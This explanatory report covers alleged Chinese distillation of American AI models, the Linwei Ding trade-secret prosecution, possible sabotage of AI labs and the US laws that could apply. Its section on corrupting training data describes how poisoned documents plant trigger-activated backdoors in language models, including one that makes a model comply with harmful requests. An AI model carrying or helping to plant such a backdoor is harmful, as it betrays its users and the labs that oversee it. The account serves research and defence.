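Epoch AI's figure compares open and closed models from any country, while CAISI's concerns one model. The results also depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Applied to Epoch AI's four months, that ratio would give nearly eight, about the same as CAISI's estimate. But private tests may underrate Chinese models, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a host may serve a model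 badly.

In November 2025, CAISI also tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model at its release, and found it still behind the leading American models. K3's benchmark results, by contrast, would put it level with those models if taken at face value, according to scaling01. Lambert warns that Chinese labs approach benchmarks differently, which makes their models look somewhat closer to the American ones than they are. Kratsios similarly complains that copies appear comparable only on "select benchmarks", but a lab can also score well on selected benchmarks by training for them with its own data.

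One would expect copying a model's answers to produce a lag of a few months, because the copier has to wait for the model's release to collect them, then train on them and test the result. But a firm that copies only ideas would also arrive some months late. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that many of the most notable innovations came from the labs with the most computing power, and it discusses replicating those innovations as one way for labs with less to catch up. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and R1 followed four months later. Once the approach was known to work, a competitor could skip many failed experiments without using any of o1's answers.

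If a Chinese model overtook the American ones, that wouldn't show how much copied output had helped it, either. Lambert points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was at one point ahead of the larger Opus. He thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well. A model distilled from another can surpass it if its developer works quickly and adds good training of its own.

The pattern of Chinese models' strengths is just as ambiguous. Remler and Hayum note that these models come closer to American ones on programming tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Programming may be easier to copy, or Chinese developers may put their limited resources into programming because customers pay for it.

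### The comparison that would settle it

Remler and Hayum describe the experiment that would measure the benefit directly. Someone would train the same Chinese base model twice under identical conditions, once with the copied data and once without. Let $S_{\text{with}}(C)$ and $S_{\text{without}}(C)$ be the two models' scores after each has used an amount of computing $C$. The benefit of copying is then

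$$U(C)=S_{\text{with}}(C)-S_{\text{without}}(C)$$

The sceptics' case is about how $U$ changes as $C$ grows. If they are right, the early advantage from copied examples mostly disappears after extensive reinforcement learning. If the agencies are right, the gap stays large, or closing it without copied data takes more extra computing than a Chinese lab could afford. The amount of extra computing would also show how much money copying saves and, for a lab with a fixed number of chips, how much time.

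DeepSeek's test with Qwen comes closest to this. It found a gap of more than 25 points, but it compared training on examples alone with reinforcement learning alone, while the accused firms use both. Measuring at only one computing budget could also mislead, because in OpenAI's test of hidden reasoning, described earlier, the student with the full traces kept its advantage after further training only when both students had the largest budget.

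Nobody outside the firms can run the full experiment, because it would require the developer's base model, its private training data and the copied answers, which are scattered across several American companies. Remler and Hayum estimate that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today.

Even the firms would struggle to keep copied material out of the "without" model. The Zyphra developer doubts that Microsoft fully managed this with a recent model meant to develop its reasoning from scratch, because reasoning traces are now widespread on the internet. Chinese labs also learn from one another's open models, so a firm that never queried Claude may still have Claude's answers in its training data.

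An easier test is to see what happens when copying becomes harder, as Anthropic says it now is on its own platform. If distillation is the core of the six firms' development, a lasting reduction in copying from all the American labs should make the firms' next models noticeably later or weaker. If Xu is right, it should cause only a short delay, mostly at independent labs such as Moonshot and much less at Alibaba. The test only works if copiers can't switch to another lab's models, as some reportedly did. The November restrictions on rented chips also make the result harder to interpret, because they could slow the same companies over the same months.

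## Theft by insiders and the criminal charges against Linwei Ding

An AI lab's employees may have access to files that customers never see. In 2022 and 2023, the Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers and became involved with two Chinese start-ups. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage for China's benefit. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, leaving only the theft convictions.

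### What prosecutors have to prove

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes. Section 1832 of the criminal code covers trade secret theft for anyone's benefit. Section 1831, which carries heavier penalties, covers theft that benefits a foreign government. The table lists the elements as prosecutors charged them in the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) and the maximum penalties from Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

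| Element | Trade-secret theft (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly taking, copying or possessing a trade secret without permission | The same |
| Benefit | Intent to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit | Intent to benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent, or knowledge that the theft would do so |
| Harm | Awareness that the theft would injure the owner | Not required |
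| Commerce | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
| Maximum per count | 10 years and a $250,000 fine | 15 years and a $5 million fine |

An engineer who gave a trade secret to a foreign ministry could be guilty of economic espionage even if nobody stood to make money. If he took it to a private competitor instead, whether in Shanghai or California, he would be guilty only of trade secret theft.

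Under the Act, a "foreign instrumentality" can be any entity "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government", according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. A nominally private company could therefore qualify if a foreign government substantially sponsored it.

The foreign government also doesn't have to take part in the theft. Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated what he did. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, ruling that the text of section 1831 requires no such involvement, Courthouse News reported. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in New York, had considered the same argument in *United States of America v. Xiaoqing Zheng* (2024). It held that an intent to benefit a foreign government or instrumentality is enough,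 according to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Zheng*. Prosecutors can therefore bring the charge without evidence from Beijing, but they have to prove what the defendant had in mind, and when.

### How Ding copied the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that helps GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. He had permission to read the files he later took. According to the indictment, he copied text from internal documents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Google logged file transfers by its employees, but prosecutors wrote that this method helped Ding avoid immediate detection. The uploads began on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year.

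Prosecutors sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of theft and one count of espionage for each. The categories cover the design of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and of its GPU machines. They also cover the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card with its software. None of the categories consists of model weights, so anyone with these files would still have had to train a model. Reuters reported that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

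Prosecutors told the court that Ding transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, but claimed that only 105 of them contained trade secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. In its press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the Department of Justice gave a figure of more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Those pages are presumably the 105 documents, which would have averaged about 20 pages each.

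Ding's first known contact with a Chinese firm came three weeks after the first upload. On 13 June 2022, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology began emailing him about a job. The start-up planned to make software for speeding up AI work on GPUs. According to the emails, it had offered to make him chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu.

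By May 2023, he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's supercomputing technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). He did not tell Google about either company.

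Google first noticed Ding's activity in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He also signed a statement that he had deleted every copy he had, but didn't mention the thousand files in his other account. The Justice Department said he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer later that month.

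On 29 December, three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Its security staff then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China, including the day he gave the investigator his assurances.

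FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Eighteen officers and agents arrived at about six in the morning, according to the *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court barred the statements Ding made that morning because the officers had violated the Miranda rule, which requires police to inform suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody. It allowed the evidence from his devices because he gave up his passwords voluntarily.

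### Whether the documents were trade secrets

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage.

At trial, Ding's lawyers didn't dispute that he had copied the documents. They mainly argued that the documents weren't trade secrets, because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. They said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that the company's system for labelling confidential files was incoherent.

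Prosecutors had described much tighter protection in the indictment. They wrote that Google put guards and cameras at its buildings, required two-factor login, made every employee sign a confidentiality agreement, limited network access for staff who travelled to China, and restricted the secrets in all seven categories to employees whose work related to them. Both descriptions could be accurate if the widely available documents were mostly among the 1,150 that prosecutors did not call trade secrets. In any case, the law requires reasonable measures, not the best available ones, and a company can hardly build a supercomputer without giving many of its engineers access to documents about it.

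Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, also told the jury that Ding had done nothing with the files: "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." This argument was weaker, because theft under section 1832 is complete once someone takes a secret with the required intent. Not using the files might suggest that Ding never had that intent, but he had told investors that Zhisuan would copy and modify Google's technology. Prosecutors argued that the documents would have let him "skip huge parts of the design process".

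The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. Judge Chhabria later rejected his claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, as Law360's *USA v. Ding* noted in June. At the end of June, Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or order a new trial, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

### Why the espionage convictions fell

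Chhabria had doubts about the espionage charges well before the trial. In April 2025 he indicated that he would probably let them stand, Law360 reported, but he also voiced a suspicion that the decision to prosecute had depended on the country being China.

The problem was that prosecutors charged Ding with thefts between June 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to help the Chinese state came from later in 2023. In November he circulated a presentation that cited Chinese government policies on AI. In December he prepared an application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach "the international level" in computing infrastructure. An internal Zhisuan memo from the same month showed that the company hoped to sell to government agencies and universities. The Justice Department also said that trial evidence showed Ding meant to help two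 state-controlled entities, including by developing an AI supercomputer.

Prosecutors tried to prove Ding's earlier intent in two ways. The first was to infer it from what he did in the autumn. Casey Boome, one of the prosecutors, argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding planned to work with Chinese state entities as early as May 2022. Judge Chhabria called a similar argument "too great a leap" in May. At the next hearing he said it was "very hard" to find that Ding had the intent in April because of what he did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. His objection seems right, because a man looking for investors in November may cite government policy to appeal to them, and may have thought of doing so only the week before.

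The other way was to treat the December download as part of the crime, since by then Ding was dealing with state entities. Chhabria answered that Ding had already stolen those secrets and that moving them to another device was not a new theft. He added that prosecutors had never asked the jury to convict on that basis. Fondo said they could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

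Prosecutors might have done better to charge Ding with possessing the secrets in December 2023. The indictment lists possessing a secret that one knows to be stolen as a form of both crimes, and possession, unlike copying, continues for as long as the thief keeps the file. A charge covering that month might therefore have matched the act to the intent, but prosecutors gave every count an end date of 17 April of that year.

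On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. At most, the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government".

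That last distinction is harder to apply than the one about dates. If Zhisuan had sold a state agency a computing system based on Google's designs, Ding would have made money and the agency would have benefited too. Under section 1831, it is enough that the thief knows the theft will benefit a foreign government, whatever his motive. But Ding's plans in late 2023 couldn't prove what he knew when he copied the files, so the timing was enough for an acquittal.

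The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* draws the lesson that a commercial recipient in China is not the same as the Chinese government. After the verdict, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges and said that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government". The ruling overturned that conviction less than seven months later.

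### A sentence of one year less a day

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Miller (2026) gives the fine as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

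The seven theft counts carried a combined maximum of 70 years, but federal judges seldom impose sentences near such totals. They start from sentencing guidelines, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the range in this case was zero to six months. The range in theft cases depends heavily on the size of the loss, so such a low one suggests that the court attributed little measurable loss to Ding, even though prosecutors had argued that he undercut a decade of Google's work. Google still had its designs, and no evidence at trial showed that a competitor had used them.

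The defence asked for three months of home confinement. Ding's lawyers wrote that he was the main caregiver for his eight-year-old son, that his career was over, that Zhisuan was defunct, and that he might be deported. They also argued that the publicity would be enough to deter others. Chhabria found a sentence without prison "hard to swallow". He called the crime a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and thought that zero to six months understated its seriousness.

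Twelve days earlier, in the acquittal, he had used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* interprets as a description of the theft. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he was describing different things. Ding was certainly systematic in copying documents by the same method for nearly a year, but much less so in trying to turn them into a business.

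The punishment may not deter everyone. Rongshu's offer was about $178,000 a year before the bonus and stock, so one year's salary would have covered most of the restitution and the larger fine. Another engineer would probably notice the prison term, the end of Ding's career and the risk of deportation more than the financial penalties.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, published in October when the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and its alleged backers. The Next Web noted in August that prosecutors could appeal the acquittal, but would have to persuade a higher court that a reasonable jury could have convicted him on the evidence.

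### Other insiders and whom they meant to benefit

Ding's sentence is not unusually light for technology theft. The table compares it with four others. Of those cases, only Anthony Levandowski's also involved AI, since he took secrets from Google's self-driving car programme.

| Defendant | Who stood to benefit | Conviction | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Himself and his Chinese start-up | Trade-secret theft, seven counts | One year less a day |
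| Anthony Levandowski | No foreign party named | Trade-secret theft, one count | 18 months |
| Peter Kisang Kim | A Chinese start-up that employed him | Trade-secret theft | 8 months |
| Xiaoqing Zheng | His businesses and Chinese state bodies | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage | 24 months |
| Walter Liew | A Chinese state-owned company | Economic Espionage Act offences | 15 years |

Levandowski, who became an executive at Uber, pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts. He received a longer sentence than Ding and had to pay about $756,000 in restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Unlike Ding, Kim, an engineer at the chipmaker Broadcom, consulted the stolen secrets while working for his new Chinese employer. The Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison* reports that he pleaded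 guilty, which usually shortens a sentence. A few cases can't establish a pattern, but a link to China doesn't seem to bring a long sentence by itself.

Zheng's case was closer to Ding's. Zheng sought partnerships and funding from Chinese government bodies and universities, and presented his businesses as serving China's industrial policy. The jury convicted him of conspiracy but acquitted him of, or failed to agree on, several other charges. Prosecutors may find it easier to link a defendant's intentions to a conspiracy than to the copying of particular files, because a conspiracy is an agreement that can last for years. To charge Ding with conspiracy, though, they would have needed an accomplice, and the indictment names none.

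Liew got by far the longest sentence, and his dealings with the state were much better documented. According to Sidley, prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials had enlisted him to obtain DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. He allegedly signed contracts worth about $28 million to supply the process to the state-owned Pangang Group and its subsidiaries. Nobody produced comparable contracts in Ding's case.

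### Why the defendants are people and not companies

Pangang was the first company owned by the Chinese government to face charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and the case shows how hard such prosecutions are.

The Justice Department charged Pangang and three subsidiaries in 2012, then spent years trying to serve them with a summons. A judge repeatedly ruled that delivering the papers to a US affiliate was not enough. That obstacle helped prompt a 2016 change to the federal rules that clarified how to serve a foreign organisation with no US agent or address. The companies then claimed the immunity that protects foreign states. They lost on appeal in 2021 and again in 2025, partly because the Chinese government held no direct majority stake in them.

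The trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the department dropped the charges permanently and gave no explanation. The department's lawyers had won on immunity, and the rulings will make it easier to bring future Chinese defendants to trial. But they had to prove a scheme that went back to the 1990s and had taken place partly in China. Sidley concludes that a criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result against a foreign competitor, and that civil lawsuits and trade measures may work better.

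The evidence in the Ding indictment would have made a weak case against Rongshu. Prosecutors allege that its chief executive offered Ding a job and introduced him to investors. They don't allege that Rongshu asked for Google's files, received any, or knew that Ding had them. Ding also began copying the files before the first email they cite, though Reuters reports that prosecutors said Rongshu was courting him when the copying began. The other firm, Zhisuan, was Ding's own, so his conviction provides little evidence about whether established Chinese companies recruit insiders to steal.

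MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up investor, accepted Zhisuan into its programme. According to the indictment, a November 2023 agreement gave a MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of Zhisuan in return for capital. MiraclePlus denied that it invested, The Straits Times reported. The denial could still be true if the parties signed the agreement but no money changed hands, which is plausible because Google locked Ding out only weeks later. Neither the agreement nor the denial shows whether MiraclePlus knew that Ding was using stolen files.

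Criminal cases are also a poor guide to how much theft there is, because prosecutors can usually try only people they can arrest. If the FBI had come two days later, Ding might have been in Beijing. Google had missed his original uploads for 19 months, and it found them only because it learned about his speech to investors. An engineer who copied the same files and kept his business plans to himself might have resigned without anyone checking his account.

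## Sabotage of AI labs and what is on record

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that a foreign firm has sabotaged an American AI lab, and no foreign firm appears to face a US charge for doing so. Linwei Ding copied Google's files but did not damage the originals. The joint advisory of September 2026 accuses six Chinese firms of copying, and CNN's account of it mentions no sabotage. The evidence that sabotage is possible is much stronger, but it comes from experiments, other industries and Chinese companies' own offices.

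### Corrupting the training data

Labs train their models partly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could post pages that teach a model bad behavior if a lab collects them for training. Researchers call this data poisoning. A saboteur would probably want to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The lab's ordinary tests would be unlikely to include the phrase, so the model would seem normal.

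*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of training data an attacker controls hardly matters. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker needed a fixed share, such as 0.1 percent, which would be 260 million tokens of poisoned text for a model trained on 260 billion tokens. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data.

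The backdoor tested made the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1 percent of that data, as previously assumed, the attack would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

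A backdoor that produces gibberish would be of little use to a competitor, since somebody has to enter the trigger and the user would notice the result at once. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during training. They also tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made a model comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. They created it by poisoning the examples used in a later stage of training, for a version of Meta's Llama and for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. In the Llama tests, this held even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

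That second attack is harder to carry out against a real lab, because the attacker can't just publish the examples on the web. Labs often get such data from outside contractors, and an attacker might place someone among them. According to the paper, researchers have not studied this route much.

It is also unclear whether a backdoor planted through web pages would still work in a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they acknowledge they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Labs can also filter their data before training. The result covers models with up to 13 billion weights. Applying it to much larger frontier models is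 an extrapolation, but a reasonable one because the result showed no trend with model size.

No public report appears to accuse a foreign firm of poisoning an American lab's data. This is less reassuring than it would be for other kinds of sabotage, because a good backdoor stays hidden and it is seldom possible to tell from a web page who paid for it. But Chinese developers have a reason not to poison the public web, since they also train on it and would have to keep the poisoned pages out of their own data. A firm that was also distilling the American model would be damaging a source of its own training material.

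### Interfering with a training run

When a saboteur stops a training job, the lab loses the computing it has done since it last saved a copy of the half-trained model. If he also deletes the saved copies, the lab has to start again. He could also waste the whole run by secretly tampering with the code.

The best-known case happened inside ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In November 2024, the company told its staff that a former intern had attacked the training of a research project in June and July by writing and altering code. According to the notice, he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, identifies him as Tian Keyu, a graduate student at Peking University, and quotes company insiders who claim he denied the attack and blamed another intern.

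ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). It also demanded a public apology, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. But NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* reports that the company called rumours that the attack had involved more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated".

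Tian has since admitted part of it. He told an interviewer that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, which he called a wrong but "vigilante" act. 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026) describes a court ruling, reviewed by Bloomberg, that ordered him to forfeit his pay and to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of what the company had asked for. Shutting down a colleague's program is much less serious than rewriting code to ruin a project, and the reported ruling doesn't establish which he did.

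A second Chinese case involved more damage. In September 2024 an engineer at a Beijing technology company logged in to a group of servers that his department had been told to stop using. He ran a command to delete another department's files, then went home. When the company's technicians noticed 17 hours later, the command had destroyed 89 terabytes of data, including years of training material and the company's own image models. According to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), prosecutors concluded that he wanted storage space for an acquaintance's model, which he had agreed to run on the company's machines. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. It was Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

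Both cases show how much one insider can disrupt with ordinary access, but neither involved a foreign attacker or an American lab. One arose from a quarrel over resources and the other from a desire for free computing, not from competition between firms. No public case appears to show a foreign company using an insider or a break-in to disrupt an American lab's training.

### Malicious software and attacks on computing sites

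A lab's programmers install thousands of free software packages from public collections, and many of these install further packages automatically. An attacker who takes over one of these packages can get their own code onto the lab's machines without hacking the lab directly.

In December 2022 the developers of PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, warned that someone had uploaded a malicious package under the name of one of the library's components. For several days, people who installed PyTorch's test version for Linux received the malicious package, which stole information and files from their machines. It did not destroy any data, but code that can read a user's files can often delete them too. The incident is good evidence that attackers can reach AI developers through the software they install, but it does not implicate a foreign AI company.

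Attackers could also try to disable a data centre by wiping its machines or interfering with its power or cooling. The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, showed that software can physically damage equipment. It used industrial controllers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant to change the speed of centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Data centres also use industrial controllers for cooling and power. But experts generally attribute Stuxnet to the American and Israeli governments, which had resources that few companies could match. There appears to be no public evidence that a foreign firm has disabled an American lab's data centre.

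### Covert campaigns against data centres

The only public claims linking a Chinese company to an effort against American AI infrastructure involve covert influence campaigns. *China's Three-Front War on American AI* (Eastman, 2026), a September post on a conservative blog, listed "sabotage" alongside theft and espionage. The post begins with a report that OpenAI published in June.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The first group wrote comments and made cartoons arguing that data centres raise ordinary Americans' electricity bills. Fake accounts then posted these on X, often with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI does not name the company or suggest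 that it develops AI models. The operators also tried to harass Chinese dissidents.

The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected it to accounts on X that falsely claimed hackers had obtained their ChatGPT data. OpenAI could not establish which organisation the operators belonged to.

Neither campaign seems to have had much effect. OpenAI found that most posts from the second group got "little or no observable engagement", and found no evidence that the data-centre campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. OpenAI had little reason to understate their effect, since it needs more data centres and was a target.

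Other accounts of OpenAI's report attribute the campaigns to Beijing more directly than OpenAI did. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, says the operators worked "on behalf of Beijing". OpenAI's report points to provincial clients for one group and does not identify an employer for the other. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China blamed the Chinese Communist Party, although the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) also notes that the campaigns failed to attract real users.

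In August, X also reported about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which around 200 had posted about AI and energy policy, according to Mint's *Are Chinese bots influencing US citizens?*. This count doesn't measure whether the accounts had an effect, though the headline of Walker's (2026) Axios article, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, implies that they did. Axios's own summary notes that opposition was already widespread. A former Stanford researcher explains in Agents of Influence's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that a platform's login records and internet addresses may show that a network operates from China without establishing that the government directs it.

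American opposition to data centres has grown too quickly for a few hundred obscure accounts to be a likely cause. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites polls by the news site Heatmap in which voters were evenly split on having a data centre nearby in August 2025, and 71 percent were against it by May 2026. Masley acknowledges that activist groups with money from a billionaire he calls aligned with the Chinese Communist Party have blocked data centres in one or two places. That is more substantial than the fake accounts, but it involves a donor and American activists rather than a Chinese AI firm.

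Some accusations have been made without evidence. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned data centre in Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that protest organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later admitted he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026).

Such campaigns can arguably still be called sabotage. Blocking a data centre can limit a lab's work as effectively as switching one off, and a report cited by the House Energy and Commerce Committee estimates that opposition has delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. Chinese-linked accounts have also tried to block a project in another industry. According to OpenAI, a network called Spamouflage attacked an Australian company's plan for a rare-earths plant in Texas in 2022. Darren Linvill,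 a Clemson University researcher, doubts that the network could sway an American political debate. "Spamouflage is famously bad at mimicking real Americans," he said in the Associated Press article *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), which covered the network's posts about the midterm elections.

The posts about electricity prices are better described as covert influence than as sabotage. Sabotage does direct damage, while these posts had to persuade voters or officials, who could still refuse. They were deceptive mainly about who wrote them, and plenty of Americans make the same argument under their own names. The false stories about stolen ChatGPT data come closer to sabotage because they could have driven away customers, but OpenAI found no sign that they reached a wide audience.

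### What prosecutors could charge

Intentional damage to a computer would be the obvious charge for most of these attacks. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, code or command and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation. The law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. That covers deleted files, halted training runs and subtle changes that make a model worse.

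This offence depends on whether the person had permission to cause the damage, so an employee with a valid password can commit it. A first offence carries up to ten years in prison if it causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 1,000 chips idle for two and a half hours would cost $5,000.

Poisoned web pages fit the statute less well, because the lab's own software collects them. Prosecutors would have to argue that publishing a page counts as transmitting it to the lab, and that a model with a hidden flaw in its behavior is damaged even if it otherwise works normally. They would also have to prove that the page's author intended the damage.

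The Economic Espionage Act covers altering or destroying a trade secret as well as copying it. But for ordinary trade-secret theft, the defendant must intend to convert the secret to someone else's economic benefit, an intent that a person who only wants to destroy it probably lacks. Federal sabotage laws protect material, premises and utilities used for national defence. They might apply to a lab with military contracts, but prosecutors would have to show intent to harm the country's defence, and a firm might only want to get ahead of a competitor.

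Influence campaigns would require different charges. It is a crime to act in the United States as a foreign government's agent without notifying the attorney general, but that law is little use against operators who never leave China. In 2018 prosecutors charged a Russian company, the Internet Research Agency, with conspiracy to defraud the United States after it used fake American accounts to interfere in politics. The company in OpenAI's report has not been named, and it would have to be identified before prosecutors could bring a similar case.

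## Which US laws reach copying through an interface

Congress has not passed a law against distillation, although several bills are pending, so labs and prosecutors have to rely on laws that Congress and the courts developed for other purposes. Distillation by itself "is not illegal", as The Straits Times notes. But a distillation campaign usually also involves lying to get access, and some existing laws cover that.

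A hypothetical case shows how these laws would apply. An American lab refuses to serve a Chinese developer, so the developer pays a proxy reseller in Singapore. The reseller opens 10,000 accounts under invented names, claims that the users live in countries the lab serves, and pays the lab's normal prices. Over two months the developer collects five million answers and trains a competing model on them. The lab's terms forbid the false registrations and the training.

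| Law | Who can use it | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | The lab | The developer acquired or used a trade secret and had reason to know that someone had obtained it by improper means |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The lab or prosecutors | The developer intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, or went beyond its authorised access, and obtained information |
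| Wire fraud statute | Prosecutors | The developer schemed to obtain money or property through lies that mattered to the victim, using interstate or international communications |
| Breach of contract | The lab | The parties had an agreement, the lab kept its side, the other party didn't, and the lab lost something as a result |
| Copyright Act | The copyright owner, or prosecutors if the copying was wilful | Someone owns a valid copyright, and the developer copied original parts of the work |
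| Export Administration Regulations | The Commerce Department or prosecutors | Someone sent an item or technology abroad without a required licence |

Prosecutors could also charge trade-secret theft under the Economic Espionage Act, as they did in Linwei Ding's case.

### Trade secrets

In a trade secret case, the lab would first have to identify the secret. The model's weights qualify, but a developer copying through the interface never gets them. It gets only the answers, which the lab sells to any eligible customer and which customers can usually publish. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* reports that some legal specialists think model outputs are unlikely to count as intellectual property in the way a book or film does.

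A case about life insurance may give the lab a way around this. Compulife, a software company, kept an encrypted database of insurance rates but let anyone request individual quotes on its website. Competitors used a program to collect between 3 million and 43.5 million of these quotes and put them on their own sites. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (Brasher, 2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld a trade-secret judgment for Compulife. Each quote was public, but the compilation could still be a trade secret because a person could hardly collect it by hand. Compulife had never limited the number of quotes a visitor could request, but that did not change the result. The trial court had awarded about $184,000 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages.

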